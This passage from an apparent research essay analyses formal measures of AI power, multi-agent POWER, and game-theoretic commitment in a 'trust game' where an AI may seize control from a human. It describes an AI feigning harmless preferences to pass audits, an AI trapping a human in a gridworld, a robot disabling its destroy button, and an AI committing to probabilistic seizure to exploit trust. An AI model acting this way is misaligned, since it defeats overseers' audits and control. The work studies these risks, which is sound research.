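| 1/2 | 0.583 | 1/4 |
| 3/4 | 0.542 | 1/8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An AI that could only reach A would have a POWER of 1/2, so at d = 1 option B adds nothing. With nine harmful outcomes, POWER is 10/11 if nobody audits and still 1/2 if the audit is perfect. However many there are, the audit removes a fraction d of the POWER they would otherwise add.

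The proof fails if swapping the rewards changes the options available to the AI. Suppose one AI assigns a reward of 1 to A and 0 to B, and a second AI has those rewards swapped. In a fixed environment, the second AI gets as much from B as the first gets from A. With a perfect audit, the first AI gets 1 and the second gets 0, even though the building, the doors and the AIs' abilities are the same in both cases.

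Turner's extension to retargetable decision-makers doesn't avoid this problem. One can treat the AI and its auditors as a single decision procedure. Swapping the rewards changes its usual result from A to B if d is below 1/2, but if d is above 1/2, the result is usually A either way. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives an example of a procedure that isn't retargetable, a "stubborn" rule that picks A whatever its parameter. An AI combined with a perfect audit is stubborn in this sense, even if the AI alone is retargetable.

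In practice d won't be a fixed number, because auditors have to learn about goals from evidence. If their only evidence is the AI's behaviour in tests, they are responding to its policy rather than its goals. An AI that prefers B then does best by acting as if it preferred A until the tests are over. If it can do this perfectly, d is 0, every AI can reach both outcomes whatever its goal, and the permutation argument applies again. The audit restricts the AI's options according to its goals only if the auditors can detect this pretence or examine the AI's goals in a way that doesn't depend on how it chooses to behave.

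Auditors who know that AIs can beat their tests might restrict every AI. In the earlier example with two harmless outcomes and one harmful one, that restriction left each AI with a POWER of 1/2. With a perfect audit, the human could let every AI choose between the two harmless outcomes and block only those that prefer the harmful one from reaching it. POWER would then be 2/3, the same as if the harmful outcome didn't exist. The average for AIs that prefer a harmless outcome would rise from 9/16 to 3/4. Even AIs that prefer the harmful outcome would do better with a human who could read their goals than with one who restricted every AI, since their average would rise from 3/8 to 1/2.

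## Attempts to measure power with two agents

In the audit and trust examples, the AI had a POWER value but the human had only a payoff. Turner and colleagues conjectured that power-seeking AIs tend to disempower others. Testing this requires measuring every player's power in the same game, which in turn requires an assumption about how the other players behave. Researchers have tried holding everyone's strategy fixed, holding only the human's strategy fixed while the AI learns, and modelling a human who expects the worst. The choice of assumption largely determines whether an extra option can leave an AI worse off.

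### POWER in a Bayesian game

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Stavrianos and Turner, 2021) extends POWER to Bayesian games. In these games, each player has a private type, which here means a goal, and everyone knows how likely each combination of types is. The players act simultaneously, and each player's reward depends on their own type and everyone's actions. A strategy gives the probability of each action for each type.

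Let σ be a list of everybody's strategies. Let f(t, a, σ) be the reward that player i expects from action a, given type t, if the others follow σ. Then

POWER(i, σ) = the average over t of [max over a of f(t, a, σ)].

With one player, this is the average maximum reward, a simplified version of single-agent POWER. With several players, the maximum covers only player i's actions, and the others keep following σ.

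Turner explains in the comments that he first thought of power as what a player could enforce against everyone else's best efforts, but decided this wasn't quite right. By that measure, the AI in the trust game would have a power of 1 whether or not it had the option to seize control, because the human can always restrict it.

In matching pennies, for example, the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Suppose each player has only one possible goal. If both show heads, the player who wants a match gets 1 and can do no better, so that player's POWER is 1. The player who wants a mismatch could have got 1 by showing tails, so that player's POWER is also 1. The total is 2, although only one player can win. If both choose evenly at random, neither can do better than break even on average, so both POWERs are 0.

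If the opponent shows heads with probability q, a player's POWER is |2q − 1|, so it depends only on how predictable the opponent is. As Stavrianos points out in a comment, improving your own play reduces your opponents' POWER but leaves your own unchanged.

### Power scarcity

Stavrianos and Turner prove that in any constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same number c, the players' POWERs add up to at least c. The sum is exactly c if and only if the strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

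The proof starts from the fact that a player's best action earns at least as much as the strategy the player actually follows. Summing this inequality over all players shows that total POWER is at least the total actual reward, which is always c. The two totals are equal only if every player's strategy is a best response, as in a Nash equilibrium.

Total POWER therefore exceeds c by the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategy alone. When both players show heads, the one who wants a match has nothing to gain, and the other could raise their payoff from −1 to 1, so the excess is 2.

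Stavrianos and Turner use the term "power scarcity" for the broader idea that, in games with several agents, one player's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense. They suggest that POWER becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and stop missing opportunities. This fits Turner's earlier intuition that agents with different goals would fight over resources only once they were advanced enough.

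The theorem doesn't establish power scarcity for an AI whose goals merely differ from ours. In a two-player constant-sum game, the AI's reward for any outcome must be a constant c minus the human's, so the human's goal completely determines the AI's. The AI's goal can vary only if the human's varies in the opposite direction, whereas the single-agent theorems let the agent's goal vary freely. When asked whether power scarcity holds outside constant-sum games, Stavrianos replied that this was a conjecture and that they had proved only limiting cases.

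At the other extreme, all players have identical rewards. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that total POWER then equals what it would be if each player could choose everyone's actions, but this can't be true at every equilibrium. In the shared-payoff game where two learners settled on action C, each could get at most 4 while the other kept playing C, so their POWERs total 8. If each could choose both actions, the total would be 20.

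The commenter adamShimi found it nearly obvious that better play in a constant-sum game leaves opponents less room to get what they want. He became more positive about the theorem after realising that POWER measures how well a player could do with everyone else's strategy fixed, rather than how likely the player is to win. Turner replied that the result had not been obvious to him. He had expected total POWER to be constant whether or not the players were in equilibrium, and at first he didn't believe the theorem.

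Daniel Kokotajlo objected that by this definition, players collectively have more power the worse they all play. He suggested measuring "useful power" as a player's share of the total. Turner thought this would be misleading because the shares would always add up to a constant, while total power really does vary. The share would also be undefined in matching pennies at equilibrium, where the total is 0. Kokotajlo is right that the definition doesn't match what people usually mean by power, since a player can gain power just because an opponent becomes careless. But it does measure how many opportunities other players' mistakes leave open, which is what Stavrianos and Turner want.

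### Why this measure cannot show an option doing harm

The definition takes σ as given, so by the larger-menu argument, adding an action to player i's menu can't lower player i's POWER.

In the trust game, the option to seize control raises the AI's POWER if the human's strategy σ is fixed at "trust" and makes no difference if σ is fixed at "restrict". The option lowers the AI's POWER only when σ changes along with the set of options available to the AI.

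One could therefore measure POWER at the equilibrium of each game, but many games have several equilibria. In the stag hunt, Row's POWER is 4 if both players hunt stag and 3 if both hunt hare. If Row sells the hare snares, both hunt stag and Row's POWER is 4. Losing the option to hunt hare thus raises Row's POWER by 1 or leaves it unchanged, depending on which equilibrium the players would otherwise have reached. As adamShimi noted, the definition is precise because it uses the symbol σ for what the other players will do and leaves open the hard problem of finding that out.

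Stavrianos and Turner also consider only games in which all players move once, simultaneously. They leave sequential games for later, and Turner excludes the power that comes from moving first.

### Freezing the human

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Experiments in instrumental convergence*, ask whether AIs that learn faster than humans would compete with us by default. They want to compute POWER for a human and an AI acting over many steps. Extending the single-agent definition directly would require the values at a Nash equilibrium, but there may be several equilibria, so POWER would have no definite value. They avoid this problem by having the two agents learn one after the other.

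They first draw a pair of reward functions, one for each agent, from a joint distribution. The human then learns the best policy for its own rewards in a world where the AI acts completely at random. This represents a person learning to live in nature before anyone has built a working AI. The researchers then freeze the human's policy, and the AI learns the best policy for its own rewards against the frozen human. In symbols,

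π_H = the best policy for R_H when the AI acts at random,

π_A = the best policy for R_A when the human follows π_H.

After repeating this for many pairs of reward functions, they calculate

POWER_H(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V_H(s; π_H, π_A) − R_H(s)],

POWER_A(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V_A(s; π_H, π_A) − R_A(s)],

where V_H and V_A are what each agent earns from state s when the human follows π_H and the AI follows π_A. These formulas have the same form as the single-agent one, but π_H is no longer optimal once the AI has learned. The human's POWER therefore measures how well a person does with habits suited to a world that no longer exists.

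Harris and Suo justify the order of learning by speed. Humans learn much faster than evolution, so nature seems to stand still while a human learns. Similarly, a human would seem to stand still while an AI learns, because computers run at electronic speeds. The fixed human is then part of the AI's MDP, as in the folding formula with π_H in place of h.

In the trust game, the procedure's result depends on when learning stops. A human who expects a random AI to restrain itself half the time gets 1.5 on average from trusting it and 1 from restricting it, so the human learns to trust. The AI then learns to seize control, which gives it 5 and the human 0, whereas each would get 1 at equilibrium. One more round of learning would reverse this result, because a human who had experienced the seizure would learn to restrict the AI.

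The frozen human does take some account of the AI's options. If there were three ways to seize control and one way to show restraint, a random AI would show restraint only a quarter of the time. Trusting it would be worth 0.75, and the human would learn to restrict it. But this human responds to how many options the AI has, not to which of them the AI would prefer.

### Competition on a small grid

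The first experiments with two agents use a three-by-three grid. Each agent can be in any of the nine cells, which gives 81 joint states, and neither agent can block the other. Every joint state has a reward for each agent, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

If the two agents always have identical rewards, their POWERs must be identical in every state, because they receive the same reward at the same time. The AI's freedom of movement benefits the human slightly more than the human's own does. The human's POWER is 0.9139 when the human is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and 0.9206 when they swap places. The AI can make better use of the central position for their shared goal because it has adapted to the human, but not vice versa.

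When the two agents' rewards are independent, the human has the most POWER when it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner, and less when the AI has more options. The AI also has more POWER in the centre, but the human's position hardly affects the AI's POWER. Across the 81 states, the correlation between the two agents' POWERs is about −0.5, so states that are good for one tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" because the agents' goals are unrelated but their interests in intermediate positions conflict.

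They then varied how closely the agents' rewards matched. The correlation between POWERs reached zero only when the correlation between rewards was about 0.2, which they interpret as a non-trivial amount of work on alignment. This figure depends on how they mixed the two cases. At a reward correlation of 0.2, one pair in five has identical rewards and the other four have independent ones. Each state's POWER is then a weighted average of its POWER in the two extreme cases:

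POWER at correlation β = β × (POWER with identical rewards) + (1 − β) × (POWER with independent rewards).

The threshold could be higher or lower under a different scheme, such as one that makes every AI slightly sympathetic to its human instead of making a fifth of them perfect allies. Harris and Suo say that the shape of their curve depends strongly on the scheme. They also warn that correlation is a poor measure of alignment for real use. The AI's and the human's rewards can be highly correlated overall even if the AI's favourite outcome, which a powerful AI would bring about, is one of the worst for the human.

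The negative correlation also depends on how rewards are assigned. Because the rewards belong to joint states, the human's reward depends as much on the AI's position as on its own. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position, since neither can block the other, and the correlation across the 81 states would be exactly zero. Harris and Suo acknowledge that the agents interact indirectly, because each one's moves change the rewards available to the other. The conflict on this grid therefore arises from goals that concern the other agent, and it doesn't show that agents without such goals would compete.

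### Getting in each other's way

A later experiment in the same series adds physical interaction. The agents move around a maze of 31 cells, still with independent rewards. In one version they can share a cell, and in the other they can't, so an agent in a corridor blocks the other agent's way. Banning shared cells reduces the number of joint states from 961 to 930.

The rule reduced the conflict between short-sighted agents. Adjacent agents restrict each other's next move, so both have more POWER when they keep apart. The correlation between their POWERs was still negative, but weaker than when they could pass through each other.

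For far-sighted agents, the rule made the conflict worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor, and an AI near its entrance can trap a human inside. The AI's POWER was highest in the states where it could do this, and the human's POWER was much lower in the cells where the AI could trap it. Harris and Suo were surprised that the AI's benefit from blocking appeared fairly abruptly as they raised the discount factor.

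This is better evidence of a conflict over power, because the AI gains from being able to trap the human even though their goals are unrelated. But the frozen human learned its habits alongside an AI that moved at random and so would seldom block the corridor for long. The human therefore had little reason to learn to avoid the corridor. A human who anticipated the trap might stay out, and the AI would then gain less from being able to block it.

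In the grid with independent goals, the human also does worse when the AI has more options, which would normally give the human a reason to restrict them. The human can't act on that reason because the procedure has already frozen its policy. The experiments can therefore show that the agents' interests conflict, but not what would happen if both agents noticed the conflict. A negative correlation also doesn't show that the AI would seek to disempower anyone, because the AI maximises its reward rather than its POWER, and the correlation weights all joint states equally, including those the agents would rarely enter.

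Harris and Suo acknowledge most of these limits. They describe their results as existence proofs based on anecdotal examples, selected from hundreds of experiments. The assumption that the AI starts out random also matters, because in early tests the trained AI could more easily exploit a human who had learned alongside a predictable AI than one who had learned alongside a random AI.

Another reader asked whether two agents with the same goal might still fight because neither could be sure of the other's intentions. Harris replied that the model is of little help with this question, because in it the AI knows everything relevant about the human's policy and the human never considers that an AI might exist. In an exchange about chess, he agreed that the model is useful for the limiting case in which AI has far outpaced humans, but not really for the transition to it, when people would still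 have time to learn from an AI's behaviour and change their own.

*Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* and the experiments also both treat reward functions as specifying an agent's goals. In a note on his website's copy of Stavrianos's post, Turner now warns that the post does this, which he considers a serious misconception about how AI works. In his view, rewards shape a system's behaviour during training but don't become its goals. The theorem and the grid calculations are still correct for agents that maximise the stated rewards, but a trained AI may not be such an agent.

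### A human who expects the worst

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure only human power and want to build a robot that is rewarded solely for increasing it. The robot neither knows nor guesses people's actual goals.

In their model, a goal is a set of states that a person might want to reach. Let V(s, g) be the probability that the person would reach goal g from state s if they were pursuing it. The person's power, in bits, is

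W(s) = log₂ of the sum over all goals g of V(s, g)^ζ,

where ζ is a number greater than 1. Someone who can reliably bring about any one of k different outcomes has a power of log₂ k, so a free choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. The exponent rewards reliability. With ζ at 2, a choice between two coin tosses, each of which could lead to either of two outcomes, gives 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and log₂ 1 is 0 bits.

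To calculate V, one has to know how people will respond to the robot. In Heitzig and Potham's model, each person acts partly from habit and partly by choosing imperfectly among the options that look best. Each has fixed expectations of other people, based on social norms. Heitzig and Potham don't assume that these expectations are correct or that people reach an equilibrium. People assume the robot will take the worst action for them among those it hasn't publicly ruled out.

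Heitzig and Potham say they chose this last assumption for the incentives it creates, not for its realism. A robot whose goal is to increase people's power does better if it rules out harmful actions in advance, because people can then safely make use of it. The assumption also deals with the problem of multiple equilibria that Harris and Suo encountered. People's behaviour depends on what the robot *could* do, not on what it *will* do, so one can calculate their behaviour first and then the robot's policy. The robot uses its own estimate of what people will achieve, which may be higher than their own pessimistic estimate.

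In the earlier notation, this makes the human's response a function of the AI's menu, r(A) or r(B), so an extra option can leave the AI worse off. In the trust game, a human who expects the worst will trust an AI that can only show restraint but restrict one that could seize control. The table shows the AI's payoff under each way of modelling the human.

| Model of the human | AI's payoff without the option to seize | AI's payoff with it |
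|---|---|---|
| Stavrianos and Turner, with the human's strategy fixed at "trust" | 3 | 5 |
| Harris and Suo, with a human who learned alongside a random AI | 3 | 5 |
| Heitzig and Potham, with a human who expects the worst | 3 | 1 |
| Equilibrium of each game | 3 | 1 |

The last two rows match only because this AI would seize control. If its payoffs for restraint and seizure were swapped, a human who knew this would trust it at equilibrium, and the AI would get 5. The pessimistic human would still restrict it, and it would get 1. Heitzig and Potham's assumption therefore exaggerates how much an AI loses by having dangerous options it doesn't want to use, whereas freezing the human underestimates how much it loses by having ones it does want to use.

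In the model, a larger menu can also reduce a person's power because people make mistakes, regardless of what other players do. The larger-menu argument relied on an agent that always picks its best option. Suppose instead that someone choosing among k options picks the one they want with probability e^β/(e^β + k − 1), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. Their power is greatest when k is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β and ζ both equal to 2, power peaks at about six options, which give 1.09 bits. Twenty options give only 0.65 bits because the person picks the wrong one more often. A robot that maximised human power would therefore limit the number of options it offered people.

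When several people are involved, the robot adds up a score for each person, giving more weight to those with little power. In the version Heitzig and Potham prefer, a person with W bits of power contributes −2^(−W). Taking away someone's last binary choice lowers their contribution from −1/2 to −1. Giving more power to someone else who already has 1 bit raises the total by less than 1/2, however much they gain, so it can't make up for the loss.

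One experiment used a small gridworld where a locked door separated a human from the place the human wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which place that was, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The test involved only one person and one obvious obstacle, but it shows that a robot can learn to help by increasing someone's options without knowing their goal.

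Heitzig and Potham find that if such a robot could disable its pause and destroy buttons, it would generally disable only the destroy button, because a destroyed robot can no longer help anyone. If it considered itself very helpful, it might disable the pause button too. It might also mislead people about one another's behaviour if that made them better at achieving their goals, or gain more power than humans have as a side effect of research that only it could understand. The researchers call for independent attempts to find flaws in the whole approach. Since they don't measure the robot's power, their results can't show whether an AI with its own goals would gain from having more options.

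### Measures from 2026

Two papers from August 2026 try to specify which properties a measure of power should have before choosing a formula. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proposes axioms for combining a person's abilities to reach different goals into a single number. One axiom is that adding a goal the person has no chance of reaching shouldn't change their power. Another is that power should increase if the person gets better at reaching a goal they could already reach fairly reliably and worse, by the same amount, at reaching a less attainable one. A plain average over goals, like the one in POWER, violates both axioms because an unreachable goal lowers the average and the shift in ability leaves it unchanged.

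*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) considers an AI that can only give advice to a human. It rejects averaging over goals, citing Thorstad's and Tarsney's criticisms of the power-seeking theorems, and assumes that the human has a single utility function. It also requires a measure of power to track the ability to change outcomes, not how good the available outcomes are. POWER fails this test because a permanently switched-off machine still has a POWER of 1/2.

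The paper also requires the adviser's power to depend on how the human responds. If the adviser's messages have no effect on what the human does, its power must be zero, however many suggestions it could make. The adviser must have as much power as an agent acting directly if the human always does what it recommends.

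## How commitment restores the value of options

Heitzig and Potham's robot can publicly rule out some of its actions before people decide how to treat it, an ability that the other measures of power leave out. Game theorists call this commitment. In the trust game, having the option to seize control hurts an AI that can't commit, but not one that can, as long as people respond to what it has committed to rather than to what it might have done instead.

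### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses a best response. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the model in 1934 to show that a firm gains if it can commit to a production quantity before its only competitor chooses one.

*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) illustrates the idea with two friends choosing a restaurant. Each gets 2 from eating together at their own favourite, 1 from eating together at the other's favourite, and 0 from eating apart. Meeting at either restaurant is a Nash equilibrium, so Nash equilibrium alone doesn't determine where they will eat. If one friend commits to their own favourite, the other's best response is to go there too, and the friend who committed gets 2.

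Let x be the leader's strategy, which may include randomising, and let BR(x) be the follower's best response to it. A leader with menu X gets

max over x in X of u(x, BR(x)).

The follower's response depends on the leader's commitment, but the leader knows the response rule, BR, and can't change it. The leader can therefore assign each commitment x a single value, v(x) = u(x, BR(x)), and choose the commitment with the highest value, as a lone decision-maker would.

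Now suppose the leader gets a larger menu Y that contains everything in X. Then

max over Y of v(x) ≥ max over X of v(x),

because the leader can still make any commitment it could make before. If the addition is a new action, the leader can commit to never taking it. The larger-menu argument failed in the trust game because option a was worth u(a, r(A)) on the smaller menu and u(a, r(B)) on the larger one. For a leader, commitment a brings the response BR(a) on both.

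This proof requires the follower to respond to the commitment, not to the menu. If people restrict every AI that has the means to seize control, whatever it has committed to, the larger menu changes the rule BR and the proof fails. The follower must also break ties the same way on both menus. Game theorists usually assume that an indifferent follower does what the leader prefers, which also ensures that a best commitment exists.

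The follower doesn't have to be rational, because the proof works for any fixed rule that turns commitments into responses. *Learning in Stackelberg Markov Games* (2025), which is about setting electricity tariffs for households with solar panels and batteries, approximates best responses with a softmax rule. Under such a rule, people usually, but not always, choose what is better for them. A larger menu still can't hurt a leader who faces them.

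### The trust game with commitment

In the trust game, the AI and the human each get 3 if the AI shows restraint. If the AI seizes power, it gets 5 and the human gets 0. If the human restricts the AI, each gets 1. Without commitment, the human restricts the AI.

Suppose instead that the AI can commit to seizing control with probability p if the human trusts it. The human's expected payoff is 3(1 − p) from trusting the AI and 1 from restricting it, so the human trusts it when p is at most 2/3. A trusted AI's expected payoff is 3(1 − p) + 5p, or 3 + 2p. The AI therefore commits to 2/3, the highest probability the human will accept, which gives it an expected payoff of 13/3, or about 4.33.

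| AI's situation | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Can't seize control | 3 | 3 |
| Can seize control, can't commit | 1 | 1 |
| Can seize control, can commit only to a definite action | 3 | 3 |
| Can seize control, can commit to a probability | 13/3 | 1 |

An AI that can't commit would give up as much as 2 to be rid of the option, while one that can commit to a probability would give up as much as 4/3 to acquire it. The ability to commit therefore gives the AI a reason to seek a dangerous capability that it would otherwise have reason to avoid.

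The arithmetic also covers committing to a partial seizure, which may sound less artificial than committing to a lottery over seizing control. If the AI could commit to taking a share p of what the human controls, and payoffs changed in proportion, it would take two-thirds.

The human gains nothing from the AI's ability to commit to a probability. The AI raises p until trusting it is no better than restricting it, so the human ends up with 1, the same as without commitment. If the AI could commit only to a definite action, it would choose restraint and both would get 3. If the human restricts the AI when indifferent, the AI has to accept a slightly lower payoff. At a p of 0.66, for example, the human gets 1.02 and the AI gets 4.32.

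Heitzig and Potham's pessimistic human would restrict the AI whenever p is above zero. The AI therefore does best by committing to complete restraint, which gives it 3. The option to seize control neither helps nor hurts this AI.

### Whether it pays to commit

The larger-menu argument compares a leader's payoffs under two menus. One can also keep the menu fixed and compare a player's payoffs from leading with those from choosing at the same time as the other player. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*) prove that in two-player games where the leader can commit to a randomised strategy, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as the same player's Nash and correlated equilibrium payoffs in the simultaneous game.

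In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator randomly picks a combination of actions and privately tells each player their part, and no player can gain by disobeying. A traffic light does roughly this for two drivers at a crossroads.

If the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor, commitment gives the leader at least its payoff in any Nash equilibrium. The leader can commit to its equilibrium strategy, to which the follower's equilibrium strategy is already a best response, and another commitment may give it more. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, describe an argument that extends this result to mediators. Each recommendation a mediator makes to the follower corresponds to a distribution over the leader's actions. The leader can commit to the distribution that is best for it, which gives it at least the average payoff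 across recommendations.

Von Stengel and Zamir compare sets of payoffs because the games with and without commitment can each have several equilibria. Suppose the leader has only one strategy and the follower is indifferent between giving it a payoff of 0 or 1. Commitment makes no difference, and the leader may get anything from 0 to 1 in either game. Its worst payoff as leader, 0, is below its best Nash payoff, 1, although the two sets are identical.

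The result depends on the committing player being able to randomise. In matching pennies, a player who must commit to heads or tails always loses and gets −1, because the follower sees the choice and plays against it. The average payoff in the equilibrium of the simultaneous game is 0, and committing to a fair coin toss restores that average.

Randomising can also give a leader more than any Nash equilibrium would. Letchford and colleagues use this example, in which the leader chooses the row.

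| | Follower plays left | Follower plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Without commitment, the leader plays up, which is better for it whatever the follower does. The follower then plays left, and the leader gets 1. If the leader commits to playing down, the follower plays right and the leader gets 2. If the leader commits to playing up or down with equal probability, the follower is indifferent and plays right, and the leader gets 2.5 on average.

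According to *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016), if a leader's best commitment is a definite action, that action and the follower's response form a Nash equilibrium, except in games with certain coincidental ties. If they didn't, the leader would prefer some other action against the same response. When the follower strictly prefers that response, the leader can gain by mixing in a small chance of the other action, because the response won't change. In the example above, committing to playing down already gives the leader more than the only Nash equilibrium does, and mixing in some chance of playing up gives it still more. The trusted AI likewise gains by mixing seizures into a commitment to restraint.

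With three or more players, von Stengel and Zamir find that most of these conclusions no longer hold. One difficulty is that the followers have to respond to each other as well as to the leader. Suppose two overseers must both approve an AI that has committed to restraint. Each gets 3 if both approve, an overseer who approves alone gets 0, and an overseer who refuses gets 1. Each overseer does best by approving if the other approves and by refusing if the other refuses, so the same commitment can lead to either trust or restriction.

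Gerstgrasser and Parkes add a rule, which they call an oracle, that specifies which equilibrium the followers reach. If that rule stays the same, having more options can't hurt the leader. But if acquiring a dangerous option makes each overseer doubt that the other will approve, the AI may be worse off, even though its commitment hasn't changed.

### Tearing off the steering wheel

The best-known examples of commitment involve giving up options. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 0, and if neither does, each gets −10. In one equilibrium of the simultaneous game, each driver swerves with probability 0.9 and has an expected payoff of −0.1. But if one driver visibly tears off the steering wheel, the other's best response is to swerve, which gives the first driver 1.

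The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by visibly giving up freedom of choice, because the opponent then has to adjust.

Giving up options is useful to an agent that has no better way to bind itself. Extra options can't hurt a leader, but the driver tears off the wheel in order to become one. A driver who could commit to going straight in some other way would get the same payoff with the wheel still attached. Similarly, destroying the means of seizing control would raise an AI's payoff from 1 to 3 if it can't commit, but lower it from 13/3 to 3 if it can commit to a probability.

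In a comment on the multi-agent version of POWER, Turner observed that a driver only has to convince the other driver that the steering wheel will come off, and doesn't have to tear it off first. He described this as coming first in "logical time", and suggested that some decision-making algorithms may be especially good at it. The multi-agent definition of POWER leaves out this advantage, which could decide whether gaining a capability is worthwhile.

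### Which goals commitment helps

Commitment also restores much of the permutation argument. The human's best responses depend on the AI's commitment and the human's goals, but not on the AI's goals. If the human breaks ties in the AI's favor, the AI in effect chooses both a commitment and one of the human's best responses to it. The set of such pairs is the same whatever the AI's goal, so swapping the AI's rewards doesn't change the options available to it.

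In the trust game, an AI that can commit can bring about either restriction or any mixture of restraint and seizure in which the probability of seizure is at most 2/3. Suppose the human's payoffs stay fixed, while the AI's rewards for restraint, seizure and restriction are 3, 2 and 1 in any order. The AI does best by being trusted in four of the six possible orders and by being restricted in the other two, the same proportions as for the machine that could stay on or be off. The prediction that most goals favour avoiding restriction therefore holds again, but no AI can make seizure certain, whatever its rewards.

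In the example with two harmless outcomes and one harmful one, the human gains 1 from a harmless outcome, loses 3 from the harmful one, and gets 0 from confining the AI. When the AI can't commit, the harmful option reduces its POWER from 2/3 to 1/2. If the AI commits to choosing the harmful outcome with probability q and a harmless one otherwise, leaving it free is worth (1 − q) − 3q to the human, who will therefore do so if q is at most 1/4.

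An AI that prefers a harmless outcome commits to it completely. One that prefers the harmful outcome commits to it a quarter of the time and to its favourite harmless outcome otherwise. For a lone agent, the third outcome would add 1/12 to POWER. An AI that can commit gets a quarter of that, so

POWER = 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/12 = 11/16, or about 0.69.

One AI in twelve now ends in the harmful outcome, whereas none did when the human confined them all. The human still does better on average, getting 2/3 instead of 0, because the AIs with harmless preferences can now commit to acting on those preferences. In the trust game, every AI had the same goal and only the AI gained from randomised commitment. When goals vary, commitment can also help people by making most AIs safe to leave free.

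### Commitment in games with many states

A leader in a stochastic game commits to a policy that covers every state. The folding formula turns this policy into transition probabilities, so the follower faces an ordinary MDP and the fixed-environment assumption holds exactly for the follower. The leader must choose among policies that each bring about a different response. The literature on performative reinforcement learning calls the leader's best commitment the performatively optimal policy.

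In an MDP, some policy is best from every state at once. *Stationary Strong Stackelberg Equilibrium in Discounted Stochastic Games* (Bucarey, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2019) shows that a leader may have no such policy. The trust game is a simple example if we treat it as having two states, one before the human decides whether to trust the AI and one after the human has trusted it. The AI's best policy from the first state is to seize control with probability 2/3, but from the second it is to seize control for certain.

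The usual way of solving an MDP, by working backwards from the last state, therefore fails for a leader. Under this method, the AI seizes control in the second state and the human restricts it in the first, so the AI gets 1 instead of the 13/3 it could have had. Bucarey and colleagues identify classes of games in which state-by-state methods find the leader's best policy, such as those where the follower chooses its best response without considering the future.

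Researchers have disagreed about whether a leader's policy needs memory. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, say that policies that depend only on the current state are enough. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues, in *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, reply that such policies are generally not optimal. Bucarey and colleagues credit Vorobeychik and Singh with a much narrower result, that an equilibrium in such policies exists when both players have the same rewards.

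The repeated prisoner's dilemma supports Letchford and colleagues. A leader without memory can't reward or punish the follower's earlier moves, so the follower always defects, and the leader's best commitment is to defect too. With the payoffs used earlier for tit-for-tat and a discount factor of 0.9, the leader then gets a total of 10. A leader that commits to tit-for-tat gets 30, because the follower's best response is to cooperate.

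The leader can get even more by using a threat. Suppose it commits to defecting at random in 8/13 of rounds for as long as the follower cooperates, and to defecting forever if the follower ever defects. The follower then gets about 11.5 whether it keeps cooperating or defects at once and is punished. If it breaks ties in the leader's favor, it cooperates and the leader gets about 42.3. Punishing forever would also hurt the leader, so the threat works only because the leader is committed to carrying it out.

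A leader may also gain by controlling when the follower learns something. In an example from Letchford and colleagues, the follower can take 2 immediately, leaving the leader with nothing, or go on to a fork. Stopping at the fork gives the leader 2 and the follower 1. Continuing leads to a final stage, where the leader gets nothing but chooses whether the follower gets 3 or 0.

The leader commits to choosing by a coin toss biased slightly towards 3 and to revealing the result when the follower reaches the fork. The follower expects slightly more than 2 from going on, and the leader gets slightly less than 1. If the leader reveals the result before the follower's first choice, the follower takes the 2 whenever the result is bad and continues to the end whenever it is good. If the leader reveals it only after the fork, the follower expects about 1.5 from going on and takes the 2 immediately.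 In both of these cases, the leader gets nothing. In single-round two-player games, by contrast, such signals never help a leader.

Finding the best commitment can be very hard. Efficient algorithms exist for one-round games with two players. But Letchford and colleagues prove that if the leader has a limited memory or can't send signals, the problem is NP-hard in stochastic games, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that works in every case. One of their proofs uses a game in which each available commitment benefits the leader by some amount and harms the follower by some amount. The follower will play along only if the total harm stays below a limit, so the leader has to find the most valuable set of commitments that the follower will tolerate. This is the knapsack problem, a standard NP-hard problem. An AI with many ways to exploit people's trust would face a similar problem.

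The value of commitment also varies widely between games. In one game from Letchford and colleagues, the leader gets ε without commitment and 1 − ε with it. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the ratio has no upper limit. The gains were more modest in randomly generated games, where they compared the leader's best commitment with its best correlated equilibrium, and both with a correlated equilibrium that splits the gains fairly evenly. Most of the benefit came from selecting a favourable equilibrium, especially when the players were patient, and the benefit of commitment shrank as the number of actions grew. Random games need not resemble dealings between people and AI systems, but these results suggest that a leader's advantage often comes from choosing which of several equilibria the players settle on.

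### Turning the leader's problem into a single-agent one

Gerstgrasser and Parkes show how a leader can learn its best commitment using standard single-agent methods. They divide each episode into two parts. In the first, the follower's algorithm presents the leader with various situations, and the leader chooses an action in each but gets no reward. In the second, the two play the real game, with the follower playing its best response to those choices.

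The questions and answers are now part of the episode's history, so the follower's behaviour depends on things that have already happened. The whole episode is therefore a partially observable MDP with fixed transition probabilities. The environment can now include people who respond to a policy before it has acted, because asking about the policy gives them a history to respond to.

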